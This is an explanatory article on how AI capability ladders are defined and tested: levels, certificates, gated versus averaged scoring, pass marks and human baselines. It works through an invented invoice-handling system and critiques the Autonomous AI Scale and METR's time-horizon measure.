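# Capability ladders for AI systems: how graded levels are defined, tested and refused

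## What a capability ladder is and what a certificate claims

A capability ladder is an ordered set of levels for AI systems, each with a list of things a system must do under test. Testers run a system on a set of tasks and award it the highest level whose requirements it has met. Researchers and companies have drawn up ladders for general intelligence, for business software, and for dangerous skills such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

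### From a score to a certificate

In an invented example, a company sells Tally, an AI system that handles supplier invoices. A testing laboratory gives it 300 tasks: 100 invoices to match with orders, 100 batches that may contain a duplicate bill, and 100 billing errors that require a letter to the supplier. Tally gets 94, 91 and 83 right, respectively.

Those numbers and the total of 268 out of 300 are scores. A score records performance on particular tasks on a particular day. The tasks, scoring rules and test conditions make up the battery.

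"Tally can handle ordinary invoices" is a larger claim about capability, inferred from the scores. It holds only if the test invoices resemble the ones customers receive, the developers did not train Tally on them, and customers run Tally much as the laboratory did. The last condition matters because changing a model's harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can use during a test, can change its score a great deal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Prompts, tools, time and the user's skill matter too, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

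Suppose a bookkeeping ladder has three levels. Level 1 requires 80% on matching invoices. Level 2 requires 80% on each of the three kinds of task. Level 3 requires the same on invoices in layouts and languages that are new to the system. Tally reaches Level 2. If it had got only 70 letters right, its total would still have been 85%, but it would have stayed at Level 1. High scores elsewhere cannot make up for failing a condition like this, which is called a gate. The 80% is its threshold.

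A certificate is a statement by a named party that a specified system met a level's conditions on a given date. Tally's might read, "On 3 March, the laboratory found that Tally 2.1, with the listed tools, met Level 2." This certificate would not cover Tally 2.2, and it would not establish whether any firm should let Tally pay bills.

Real proposals are about as narrow. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) want third parties to certify agents, which are AI systems that take actions, often through software tools. A change in an agent's specification or surroundings would invalidate its certificate. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) grade released versions of agents on eight levels of engineering maturity but decline to call the result a certification. They report a level only with its date, the versions of the method and judging models,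 and whether the assessor was the developer, an adopter or an independent party. A new release cancels the level. These limits matter because a new tool or a looser safety filter can materially change how a deployed system behaves (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), so a finding about the tested configuration may not hold for the one in use.

### Why people want levels

The most obvious reason is comparison. A buyer choosing between Tally and two rivals will not read three test reports, each with its own tasks and terms. Lassiter and Bent (2026), for example, note in *Defining AI Agents* that people use the word "agent" for a system that calls tools, for one that pursues a multi-step objective and for one that adapts over time, though each needs a different kind of evaluation. A shared level makes systems comparable by leaving out detail, so on the bookkeeping ladder a system with 99 good letters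 and one with 83 look the same.

Levels also help people decide what to permit. A firm might let Level 2 systems write to suppliers but reserve payments for Level 3. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) expect that rules without gradations will treat different kinds of agents alike, creating "unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". AI developers' safety frameworks use levels in this way, requiring stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability, as the policy wording in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) illustrates.

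People also argue over what words mean, above all AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities). *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a Tech Trenches newsletter article, reports that until April 2026, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI counted as having reached AGI. In September 2026, the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI spoke of AGI as having arrived, but AGI Society observed that neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

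*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the definitions based on task performance. It failed under three families: one that places systems on a scale of capabilities (Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework), one that compares mental profiles with a human's, and one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic family produced no verdict for lack of evidence about AI replacing labor. One person chose and scored the definitions, and the models have improved greatly since, so the particular verdicts may not last, but the cause of the disagreement will, because the definitions measure different things. Testing can establish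 whether a system met Level 3 of a particular ladder, but more testing will not settle whether Level 3 should be called AGI, because that depends partly on what people value.

### The older ladders

Level scales for machines go back at least to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from that scale to the present. Its best-known descendant is the six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), which the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. The levels depend on how driving is divided between the human and the system. At Level 2 a human still performs part of the driving, and at Level 3 the automated system performs all of it while engaged. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation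 Systems* (2021), imposes no requirements on vehicles. It assigns levels by designed role, not actual performance, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

NASA developed technology readiness levels, which describe a technology's progress from basic principles through laboratory trials to proven use in operation. Such scales can become mandatory to consider over time. The US Defense Department adopted a related scale for manufacturing in 2005, and by 2011 it had to consider that scale when choosing contractors for major programs.

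AI ladders have borrowed from both traditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the six driving levels into six levels of agent autonomy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts two of SAE's more detailed ideas. The limited domain in which a vehicle may drive itself becomes the domain in which a software policy is valid, and the fallback to a safe condition becomes a rollback to a stable state. *RAIL* (2026), a readiness scale for AI projects, adds caps on the level a project can reach. If it is unclear whether a project may lawfully use its data, the project cannot rise above a certain level, however advanced its experiments are.

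SAE's levels have no pass mark for AI ladders to borrow. A vehicle can be Level 4 by design and still drive badly. Anyone who copies the six-level format and reads the number as a grade of ability is giving it a meaning that SAE did not.

### Stages in prose and conditions with numbers

A descriptive ladder names stages in prose. SAE International's summary, *Automated Driving*, calls its levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ladder, a system with "partial autonomy" can carry out a range of automated tasks while the person in charge stays ready to take over. Tally does three kinds of invoice work, and two sensible assessors could disagree about whether that counts as a range, and so whether Tally qualifies, without either making a mistake.

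A gated ladder replaces prose descriptions of each level with measurable conditions, so that assessors with the same data should reach the same answer. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines levels 0 to 4. Level 1 requires, among other things, that a system use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions shift mildly. Level 2 requires a measured rate of improvement to stay above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain.

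The numbers are still a matter of judgment. The numbers in the Kardashev-style scale are defaults that may be tightened for each domain, and Naik and colleagues chose their own thresholds and have not yet calibrated them. Numbers also do not guarantee repeatable results. In the AgentStripes trial, language models assigned the same level in 27 of 30 cases when they judged the same evidence a second time, but in only 11 of 22 when the evidence they were given changed.

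An advantage of defining levels in prose is that the definitions go out of date slowly. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids tying levels to particular benchmarks because new techniques would soon make those levels obsolete or misleading. Prose definitions suit a company's internal rules better than a public certificate, since a developer whose system fails will want to know exactly what it failed.

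### Capability, autonomy and evidence

A level number can grade different things. Capability levels describe what a system can do, autonomy levels describe how much it is allowed to do alone, and evidence levels describe how well someone has supported a claim about the system.

Zheng and colleagues, most of them at ExxonMobil's technology arm, give every agent both a capability level (C1 to C5) and an allowed autonomy level (A1 to A5). One of their deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 because it can plan and finish a whole workflow from a stated goal. But the company runs it at A3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because a mistake in sizing equipment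 for the bottom of a well is hard to reverse.

In that scheme, capability limits autonomy, so a C3 system gets A3 at most. Feng and colleagues treat the two as independent design choices. They say an agent that can only call a calculator may still be highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with no one watching. But the two are hard to separate in measurement. To find an agent's autonomy level, they propose adding human help round by round until the agent passes a set share of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring capability, whereas they define autonomy by how much human involvement the developers designed in.

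Evidence needs its own scale because a strong claim can have little evidence behind it. Naik and colleagues rate each safeguard in an agent from 0 to 3 and separately grade the evidence for it, from documentation up to independent testing. A strong safeguard supported only by documentation gets a 3 for strength and a low grade for evidence. They cite the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating product security, whose seven assurance levels describe how rigorously a product was checked, not how much protection it offers.

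*Frontier AI Auditing* applies a similar idea to whole AI companies, with four assurance levels. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks with limited access and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The fourth requires continuous verification that could catch deliberate deception, which was not feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. A high level means that auditors can be confident in their findings, which may be that the company's safeguards are poor.

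So a full description of Tally has three parts. It is at Level 2 for capability. Its owner may let it only draft letters, which a clerk then sends. The evidence is one laboratory's test on one day, which is stronger than the developer's word but weaker than repeated trials by several laboratories.

### Two ways to be wrong

With any ladder, assessors can award a level to a system that does not merit it or refuse it to one that does. Chance alone will produce both errors. Suppose the letter-writing tasks are a fair sample and Tally's true success rate on such letters is 78%, just short of the 80% standard. Tally would still get 80 or more out of 100 right in over a third of tests. If its true rate were 82%, it would score below 80 about a quarter of the time.

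Which mistake matters more depends on what people do with the level. Let *q* be the probability, given the results, that the system really meets the standard. Let *A* be the loss from a wrong award and *R* the loss from a wrong refusal. Awarding the level costs (1 − *q*) × *A* on average, and refusing it costs *q* × *R*, so awarding is the cheaper choice when

*q* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

The same test result can justify awarding a level for one firm and not for another, because mistakes cost them different amounts. Suppose a firm would let any Level 2 system write to suppliers unchecked. A wrong award would cost it $90,000 in accounting errors, and a wrong refusal would cost it $10,000 in clerks' wages, so it should want to be more than 90% sure that the system meets Level 2. Another firm uses the level only to pick systems for a free trial. Either mistake would cost it about the same, so it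 only needs to be more than 50% sure.

On a ladder of dangerous abilities, a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong award. It can leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards, while a wrong award mostly adds expense and inconvenience.

Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it costs more. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at its lowest assurance level and $1 million or more at the next. It recommends choosing the level based partly on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

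Assessors can also decline to assign a level. Naik and colleagues applied their model to 30 public agent projects and could assign a level to 18. For the other 12, the judges had not seen the files they needed, so the researchers recorded the level as undetermined, with a range. Counting those 12 as failures would have treated missing evidence as a fault in the software.

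## Combining many test scores into one level

Most ladders measure several abilities, so they need a rule for turning several scores into one level. The bookkeeping ladder required Tally to reach 80% on each of three kinds of task. Another ladder might require an average of 80%. Tally would pass under either rule, but a system that scored 100%, 100% and 40% would pass only under the second.

### Three rules

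Suppose a system has *n* scores, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, each between 0 and 1. Designers often call what each score measures an axis, and give the axes weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, which sum to *W*.

The weighted average is

(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / *W*.

With equal weights, a point gained on one axis cancels a point lost on another, so strengths make up fully for weaknesses.

The geometric mean, *G*, is the same average taken on logarithms:

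log *G* = (*w*₁ log *x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ log *x*ₙ) / *W*.

With equal weights, the geometric mean is the *n*th root of all *n* scores multiplied together. Doubling a score of 0.1 therefore raises the result as much as doubling a score of 0.4. High scores on some axes can still make up for a low score on another, but the lower that score is, the higher the others must be, and if any score is zero, the result is zero.

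The weakest-link rule uses the lowest score, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as the combined score. Requiring it to reach a threshold is the same as gating every axis at that threshold. Gated ladders usually give each axis its own threshold instead, and a system passes only if *x*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢ for every axis *i*.

The three rules can disagree a great deal about a lopsided system:

| Scores (equal weights) | Weighted average | Geometric mean | Weakest link |
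|---|---|---|---|
| Nine axes at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| All ten axes at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lopsided system ranks above the even one under the average but below it under the other two rules. If a level required 0.7, the lopsided system would still pass under the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven scores less than its reputation suggests.

Some methods compromise between these rules. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) compares 13 ways of building an index of wellbeing, one of which takes the midpoint between the lowest score and the average. That method would give the lopsided system 0.46. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the main rules into one family of formulas, which raise each score to a power *p*, average the results, and take the *p*-th root. The result is the ordinary average when *p* is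 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls toward negative infinity.

Fourati applied this family to a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which averages a system's scores in ten areas of mental ability. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 58% on that average even though it got zero for storing long-term memories. Its geometric mean was 16%. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, gave 24%.

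GPT-5's 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one in a million. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organizations use AI, has the same problem because its scaling gives the worst performer on a measure exactly zero, and it uses a floor of one in a billion. GPT-5 would have scored about 8% with that floor and about 40% with a floor of 1%. Anyone who uses a geometric mean for a level should publish the floor along with the threshold.

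The choice of rule for combining scores may hardly matter when ranking AI systems. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, compared four rules on 26 models. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means gave almost the same order, and no model moved more than three places. Taking the lowest score changed the order slightly more. The choice can matter more when assigning levels, because a level depends on whether the combined score clears a fixed threshold, and that score can change a lot while the order stays the same.

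### The Autonomous AI Scale

Przemyslaw Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale, set out in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, scores ten axes and combines a geometric mean with gates. It is unusually explicit about both the mean and the gates. The table gives the default thresholds for the scale's three upper levels and the weight of each axis in the overall index.

| Axis | What testers measure | AAI-2 | AAI-3 | AAI-4 | Weight |
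|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions taken without interruption, up to a cap | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Generality | Share of task families done to a set standard | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps it completes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Memory | How slowly performance fades over days, and recall of stored facts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Tool economy | Range of tools used, and success after their interfaces change | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 1 |
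| Self-revision | Gains from changes the system made to itself | above 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Sociality | Gain from using several agents on the same budget | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Embodiment | For robots: success, safety, and agreement between simulation and reality | optional | optional | optional | 0.5 |
| World model | Accuracy of the probabilities it states | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Economic throughput | Tasks completed to standard per dollar | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 |

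These quantities have different units, so evaluators first convert each raw result *r* to a score between 0 and 1:

*x* = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*),

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. *L* is a strong baseline, such as a well-tuned single model, and *U* is a target, such as an expert team's performance. If the baseline succeeds 50% of the time and the experts 90%, a system that succeeds 70% of the time scores 0.5. Had the evaluators set *L* at zero, it would have scored 0.78. Evaluators must publish both anchors and keep them fixed while they compare systems.

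Self-revision takes more work to measure, because a system may improve for reasons unrelated to its own changes. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new search index, and its score on unseen tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80 over the same period, so the agent gets credit for a gain of 0.04. Evaluators multiply that gain by the share of the work the agent did itself (0.9) and divide by a target gain (0.10). The result is 0.36, before the usual conversion.

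The overall index is the weighted geometric mean of the axes. Because the weights differ, the index also depends on which axis is weak. A system with nine axes at 0.9 and one at 0.1 has an index of 0.65 if the low score is on self-revision and 0.81 if it is on embodiment.

The index measures a system at one point in time, so Chojecki adds a self-improvement coefficient, κ, which is the rise in the index per unit of resources spent. If the index climbs from 0.40 to 0.43 while the system spends $1,000, κ is 0.03 per $1,000, no matter how quickly the system spends the money.

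Testers also run two pass-or-fail checks. For the maintenance check, they change interfaces and software libraries around the system for seven days. The system must keep at least 80% of its starting index with no human repairs. For the expansion check, the system must find, install and use at least one new family of tools and get significantly better at tasks that need it. The testers then disable the new tools, and the gain must disappear, which shows that the tools caused it.

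The levels draw on these measures and checks. AAI-0 is fixed automation, such as a script that fills in forms. AAI-1 is a language model that uses tools. AAI-2 is a self-improving system and requires the maintenance check. AAI-3, which Chojecki calls "Baby AGI", requires κ to reach a threshold in several domains, projects lasting at least 30 days and the expansion check. AAI-4, full AGI, requires the system to match human professionals in every task family, at a cost competitive with that of expert teams. The κ threshold has no default value, so nobody can award the top two levels until an evaluator publishes one.

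To assign a level, evaluators compute the index, then work down from AAI-4. At each level they check the axis thresholds, the maintenance and expansion checks, and whether κ is statistically significant and has lasted long enough. They return the highest level at which everything passes, with a signed report of scores and logs. No level sets a minimum for the index, which affects the result only through κ and the maintenance check.

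### Applying the scale

Chojecki demonstrates the rules only on four invented types of system with synthetic scores. The benchmark that would supply real scores has been described but not built. The synthetic scores are still enough to try out the rules.

The invented tool-using model scores 0.64 for autonomy and 0.47 for planning, which is more than enough for AAI-1, and 0 for self-revision, as AAI-1 requires. Under the geometric formula, that zero makes the whole index 0, for this model and for every other system at AAI-0 or AAI-1. But Chojecki's results list an index of 0.40 for this system and 0.13 for the scripted one. The 0.40 matches a plain average of the nine listed axes. So does the 0.47 listed for the self-improving system, for which the geometric formula gives about 0.44.

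κ is useless at the bottom of the scale, where the index stays at zero. Doubling an AAI-1 system's planning score, for example, would not change its index. But if every other axis is at 0.5 and self-revision rises from 0 to 0.01, the index jumps from 0 to 0.28. In a system with every axis at 0.5, the same 0.01 gain in planning adds about 0.001. A very large κ could therefore mean only that a system has just begun to revise itself.

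The maintenance check doesn't work either, because 80% of zero is zero and every AAI-1 system passes it automatically. The definition of AAI-1 includes the words "no closure", and "closure" is Chojecki's term for passing these checks. If "no closure" is a requirement and not just a description, no system can be AAI-1.

Some systems fit no level. The invented self-improving system reaches AAI-2, the third level, with a memory score of 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.5. If it had scored 0.49, it would have missed AAI-2. It would not have qualified for AAI-1 or AAI-0 either, because both require a self-revision score of zero and the system revises itself.

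The autonomy thresholds are also out of order. AAI-0 requires 0.95, AAI-1 requires 0.5, and even AAI-4 requires only 0.90. A simple script gets a high score because the formula counts uninterrupted actions, whether or not they succeed. Chojecki specifies scripted workflows for AAI-0 and bounded tasks for AAI-1, so the two figures may come from different tests, in which case they are not on the same scale. Either way, the levels are not cumulative, and a buyer cannot assume that an AAI-2 system would also have met the conditions for AAI-1 and AAI-0.

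The index cannot exceed 1, so a system close to the maximum on every axis can hardly raise its score. Its κ falls towards zero, and it can lose AAI-4 because its scores are already so high. Chojecki describes an optional measure that stretches the scale near the maximum, which would help, but the standard gates do not use it.

One proposed set of extra gates for promotion to AAI-2 or AAI-3 requires at least 85% of the items a system retrieves to prove correct and at most 5% to prove incorrect. The 85% threshold is redundant because the 5% limit already requires at least 95% to be correct.

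Most of these faults are easy to fix. The levels would be cumulative if each one set only minimums, with AAI-0 as the default for any system that doesn't reach AAI-1. Leaving self-revision out of the index, but keeping it as a gate from AAI-2 upwards, would stop its expected zero from cancelling the other scores. Other axes could still produce zeros, because a system that does no better than the baseline on an axis scores zero on it.

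The scale comes with a theorem that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5, Chojecki's level for superintelligence, after spending a finite amount of resources. Two of its assumptions are that every axis below its next threshold keeps rising by at least some fixed amount per unit spent, and that the system keeps passing the maintenance and expansion checks. The result follows largely from these assumptions, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that a real AAI-3 system would keep climbing.

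### Taking the worst result

Chojecki revised the scale a few weeks later in *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025). The index is now a list of scores, one for each family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory or tool use. Each family has several batteries, and its score is the system's worst result on any of them:

family score = lowest score over all batteries in that family.

A system reaches a level if every family score meets that level's threshold and still meets it when testers vary the batteries and surroundings within set limits. This applies the weakest-link rule twice, first within families and then across them. Combining the family scores into a single number is optional.

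The revision fixes several of the old problems. It drops the geometric mean, so a single zero no longer makes the whole score zero, and levels are cumulative as long as the thresholds rise from one level to the next. AAI-0 now means a system that needs human oversight at every step, nearly the reverse of the old definition, and self-improvement moves from AAI-2 to AAI-4. An AAI-2 certificate would therefore have to state which version it used, because the level means different things in each.

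Taking the worst result makes it hard for a developer to pass by choosing a favorable test, but it also lets one flawed test determine the score. Suppose a system scores 0.85 and 0.82 on two reasoning batteries and 0.40 on a third whose answer key is full of mistakes. Its reasoning score is then 0.40. Adding batteries can lower a family's score but never raise it, so an unchanged system can lose its level when testers add more.

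Nobody can run every possible battery, and the worst result might be on one that nobody has tried. Chojecki (2025), in *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space*, offers a mathematical answer, which *The Geometry of Benchmarks* adopts. If similar batteries always give similar scores, testing a well-spread sample puts a limit on how bad the untested ones can be. The limit has the form

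difference in score ≤ *K* × distance between batteries,

where *K* is a constant describing how sharply scores can change. If *K* is 2 and the nearest tested battery is 0.05 away, a tested score of 0.85 guarantees only 0.75 on the untested one.

This works only if someone knows *K*, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* gives no value for any real system. *K* might be large, given how much changing the harness alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The paper gives no numerical thresholds and analyzes no data, so for now evaluators cannot use it to award a level.

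### Gates or averages

The case for gates is that some weaknesses make a system's other strengths useless. A firm that needs a system to match invoices and write letters cannot use one that matches invoices perfectly but writes abusive letters. Fourati makes a similar argument about general intelligence, where reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. Because most real tasks draw on several abilities at once, a system with a high average can still fail at most of them. Naik and colleagues note that the ML Test Score, an older checklist for machine-learning software, similarly takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team cannot neglect any section.

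A gate checks only the score it is set on, so it can miss weaknesses in that score's components. In Fourati's breakdown of GPT-5's reasoning score, the model scored 100% on deduction, planning and understanding other people's thoughts, 50% on induction, and zero on adapting to changed rules. Its weighted average was 70%, so a gate requiring 60% for reasoning would have let it through despite its zero on adapting to changed rules. Setting a gate on every component would catch this, but would require many more gates.

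Adding required tests makes it more likely that a system will be wrongly refused a level. If a system meets ten standards and has a 95% chance of passing each test, with independent errors, it will pass all ten only 60% of the time. The lowest of many noisy scores also tends to be too low. If a system's true score is 0.80 on all ten axes and each measurement is typically off by 0.05, its lowest measured score will average about 0.72. Averaging the scores reduces this problem because high and low errors partly cancel out.

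*The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) gives some evidence of the size of this effect, from a medical exam at Heidelberg in which 147 students had to pass two written parts and a practical one. An estimated 3.5% of competent students would fail at least one part, compared with at most 2% for any single part. Because few students were truly below the standard, nearly two-thirds of those who failed would have been competent.

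These results are weaker evidence against gates than they first appear. Two equivalent rounds of the combined exam would have agreed poorly on who passed, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but the single exams did worse, at 0.33 to 0.41. Agreement was low mainly because so few students failed, which left most of the weak ones close to the pass mark. Gates did increase the number of competent students who failed, and this part of the finding is the most likely to carry over to AI systems.

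Retakes create the opposite problem. Möltner and colleagues estimated that if students had two more attempts at each part, only 0.2% of competent students would fail permanently, but more than half of incompetent students would pass without having learned anything more. A developer who may resubmit the same system until it passes has the same advantage as those incompetent students.

The other argument for averages is partial credit. Under the weakest-link rule, the score changes only when the weakest axis does. If a lopsided system's weakest axis is at 0.10, raising its nine other axes from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves its score at 0.10, although it has become much more useful for many jobs. Fourati considers the pure minimum "often too sparse to be practical" for this reason. The geometric mean can change too much when a score is near zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories had risen from 0%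 to 30%, its average would have gone from 58% to 61% and its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Someone tracking progress might reasonably think the change in the average too small and the change in the geometric mean too big.

The choice between combining scores and requiring a minimum on each test depends on whether one ability can replace another in the work the level is for. Ho, O'Malley and Vahid Roudsari (2025) reach a similar view about dentists in *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*. Combined marks tend to be more reliable, but they can pass someone who is unsafe, so the choice depends on whether every skill is essential. The Malaysian dental school they studied uses both rules. Students must show minimum clinical competence before they may sit the final exam, and marks from different parts of the exam can then make up for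 each other.

An AI ladder can copy this arrangement by setting gates for the few abilities a system needs to be safe and useful, and averaging the rest. The gates will then probably matter more than the weights. Naik and colleagues' model awards one level for every 12.5 points of a weighted score, provided the system also passes gates for basic engineering, safety and demonstrated behavior. When they applied it to 30 agents, the level thresholds decided the results, not the weights, partly because they had no evidence from actual runs. Without that evidence, no agent could rise above level 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. The weights may matter more once agents can reach the higher levels.

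## Choosing the pass mark and the size of the test

A system's level can depend heavily on the pass mark set for each gate. Nobody gave a reason for the bookkeeping ladder's 80% pass mark. If its designers had chosen 85%, Tally would have failed on letters, where it scored 83%, and stayed at Level 1. To justify a pass mark, designers can base it on what the work requires, how people do on the same test, experts' judgment of the questions, or a point where systems start to behave differently.

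### Where the number comes from

The work itself is the best starting point when someone can put costs on it. Suppose a firm saves $6 of a clerk's time on each letter a system sends unchecked, and loses $60 on each bad one. If *p* is the share of good letters, the firm gains on average when

6 > 60 × (1 − *p*),

so the system must get more than 90% right. This assumes that the test letters resemble the firm's own and that bad letters all cost about the same. A single letter that insults the firm's largest supplier might cost more than a hundred wrong dates, and then no average success rate is a safe pass mark.

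A standard drawn from real work can also be much harder to meet than a general index suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

A percentile pass mark requires the system to beat a given share of people on the same tasks. Beating those people is often not what matters, though designers who use such a mark assume it is. Most adults speak no Hungarian, so a translation system can beat 90% of them and still be useless to a translation agency. Nearly all adults can tell a fork from a spoon, so a robot at the 20th percentile may be good enough to set a table.

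Professional exams often take their pass marks from a panel of experts, using a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Each expert imagines a candidate who is only just qualified and estimates, for every question, the chance that this person would get it right. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates. For Tally's letters, a panel of clerks might say 95% for 50 routine letters, 80% for 30 about disputed charges and 60% for 20 about contract terms. That gives

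50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60 = 83.5,

so a candidate needs 84, and Tally fails by one letter. A slightly more lenient panel that said 75% and 55% for the two harder kinds would set the mark at 81, and Tally would pass.

Angoff's method has the advantage of automatically giving a harder test a lower pass mark. It is harder to apply to AI because the imaginary candidate may not resemble the system being tested. A clerk who can write about contract terms can almost certainly write a routine reminder, but an AI system's weaknesses need not follow the same order. Tally could score 84 by writing every contract letter perfectly while getting one routine letter in six wrong, and the panel did not have such a candidate in mind. Separate marks for each kind of letter would help.

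Other designers look for a natural break, where systems go from hardly ever finishing a kind of task to finishing it regularly. A ladder of dangerous abilities might put a boundary at the first success. An apparently natural break can result from the scoring method, so a boundary placed there may still be arbitrary. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 82%. This leap would look like a modest improvement if the test scored individual steps instead of whole tasks.

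### Which people to compare with

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school (high school in the US). They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but also the knowledge that people usually gain through education. The people and the systems would get the same instructions and tools.

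METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, uses a much more select group of human testers. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years' experience.

The choice of comparison group can decide whether a system reaches a level. Suppose adults in general average 40 points on a programming test, with a standard deviation of 15, and professional programmers average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a system with 70 points beats about 98% of adults and 31% of programmers. It would pass if the pass mark were the median adult's score, but fail if it were the median programmer's. Comparison with adults in general suits a claim about general intelligence,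 while comparison with programmers suits a claim about doing programmers' work. A certificate that reports "human-level" performance without naming the group could mean either.

Even when the human comparison group is well described, test designers have to choose how familiar its members should be with the work and whether to count their failed attempts. METR's professionals are new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR also averages only the times of people who succeeded, which narrows the group to those who could do the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts raises METR's estimates of what AI systems can do by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the systems complete then count as longer.

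In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human sample is too small and drawn too much from people close to METR. The sample is indeed small for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged task set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Someone awarding a level at a fixed threshold needs an accurate human baseline, while someone tracking progress can tolerate a good deal of error in it. ErnestScribbler found that an error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move AI systems' results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which those results double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

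### How often the system must succeed

METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a given rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it. Testers time people on each task, run the AI system on the same tasks, and fit the curve

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes. A more capable system has a higher *α*, and *β* describes how quickly success falls off each time the length doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5.

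*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours from its earlier task set unreliable, so that set could not have supported the 27-hour figure.

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes a model's horizon much shorter. In February 2026, METR measured the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%. (Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese press article, gives these figures for GPT-6 Astra, very likely by mistake.) Opus 4.6 would therefore reach a level defined by eight-hour tasks if the required success rate were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

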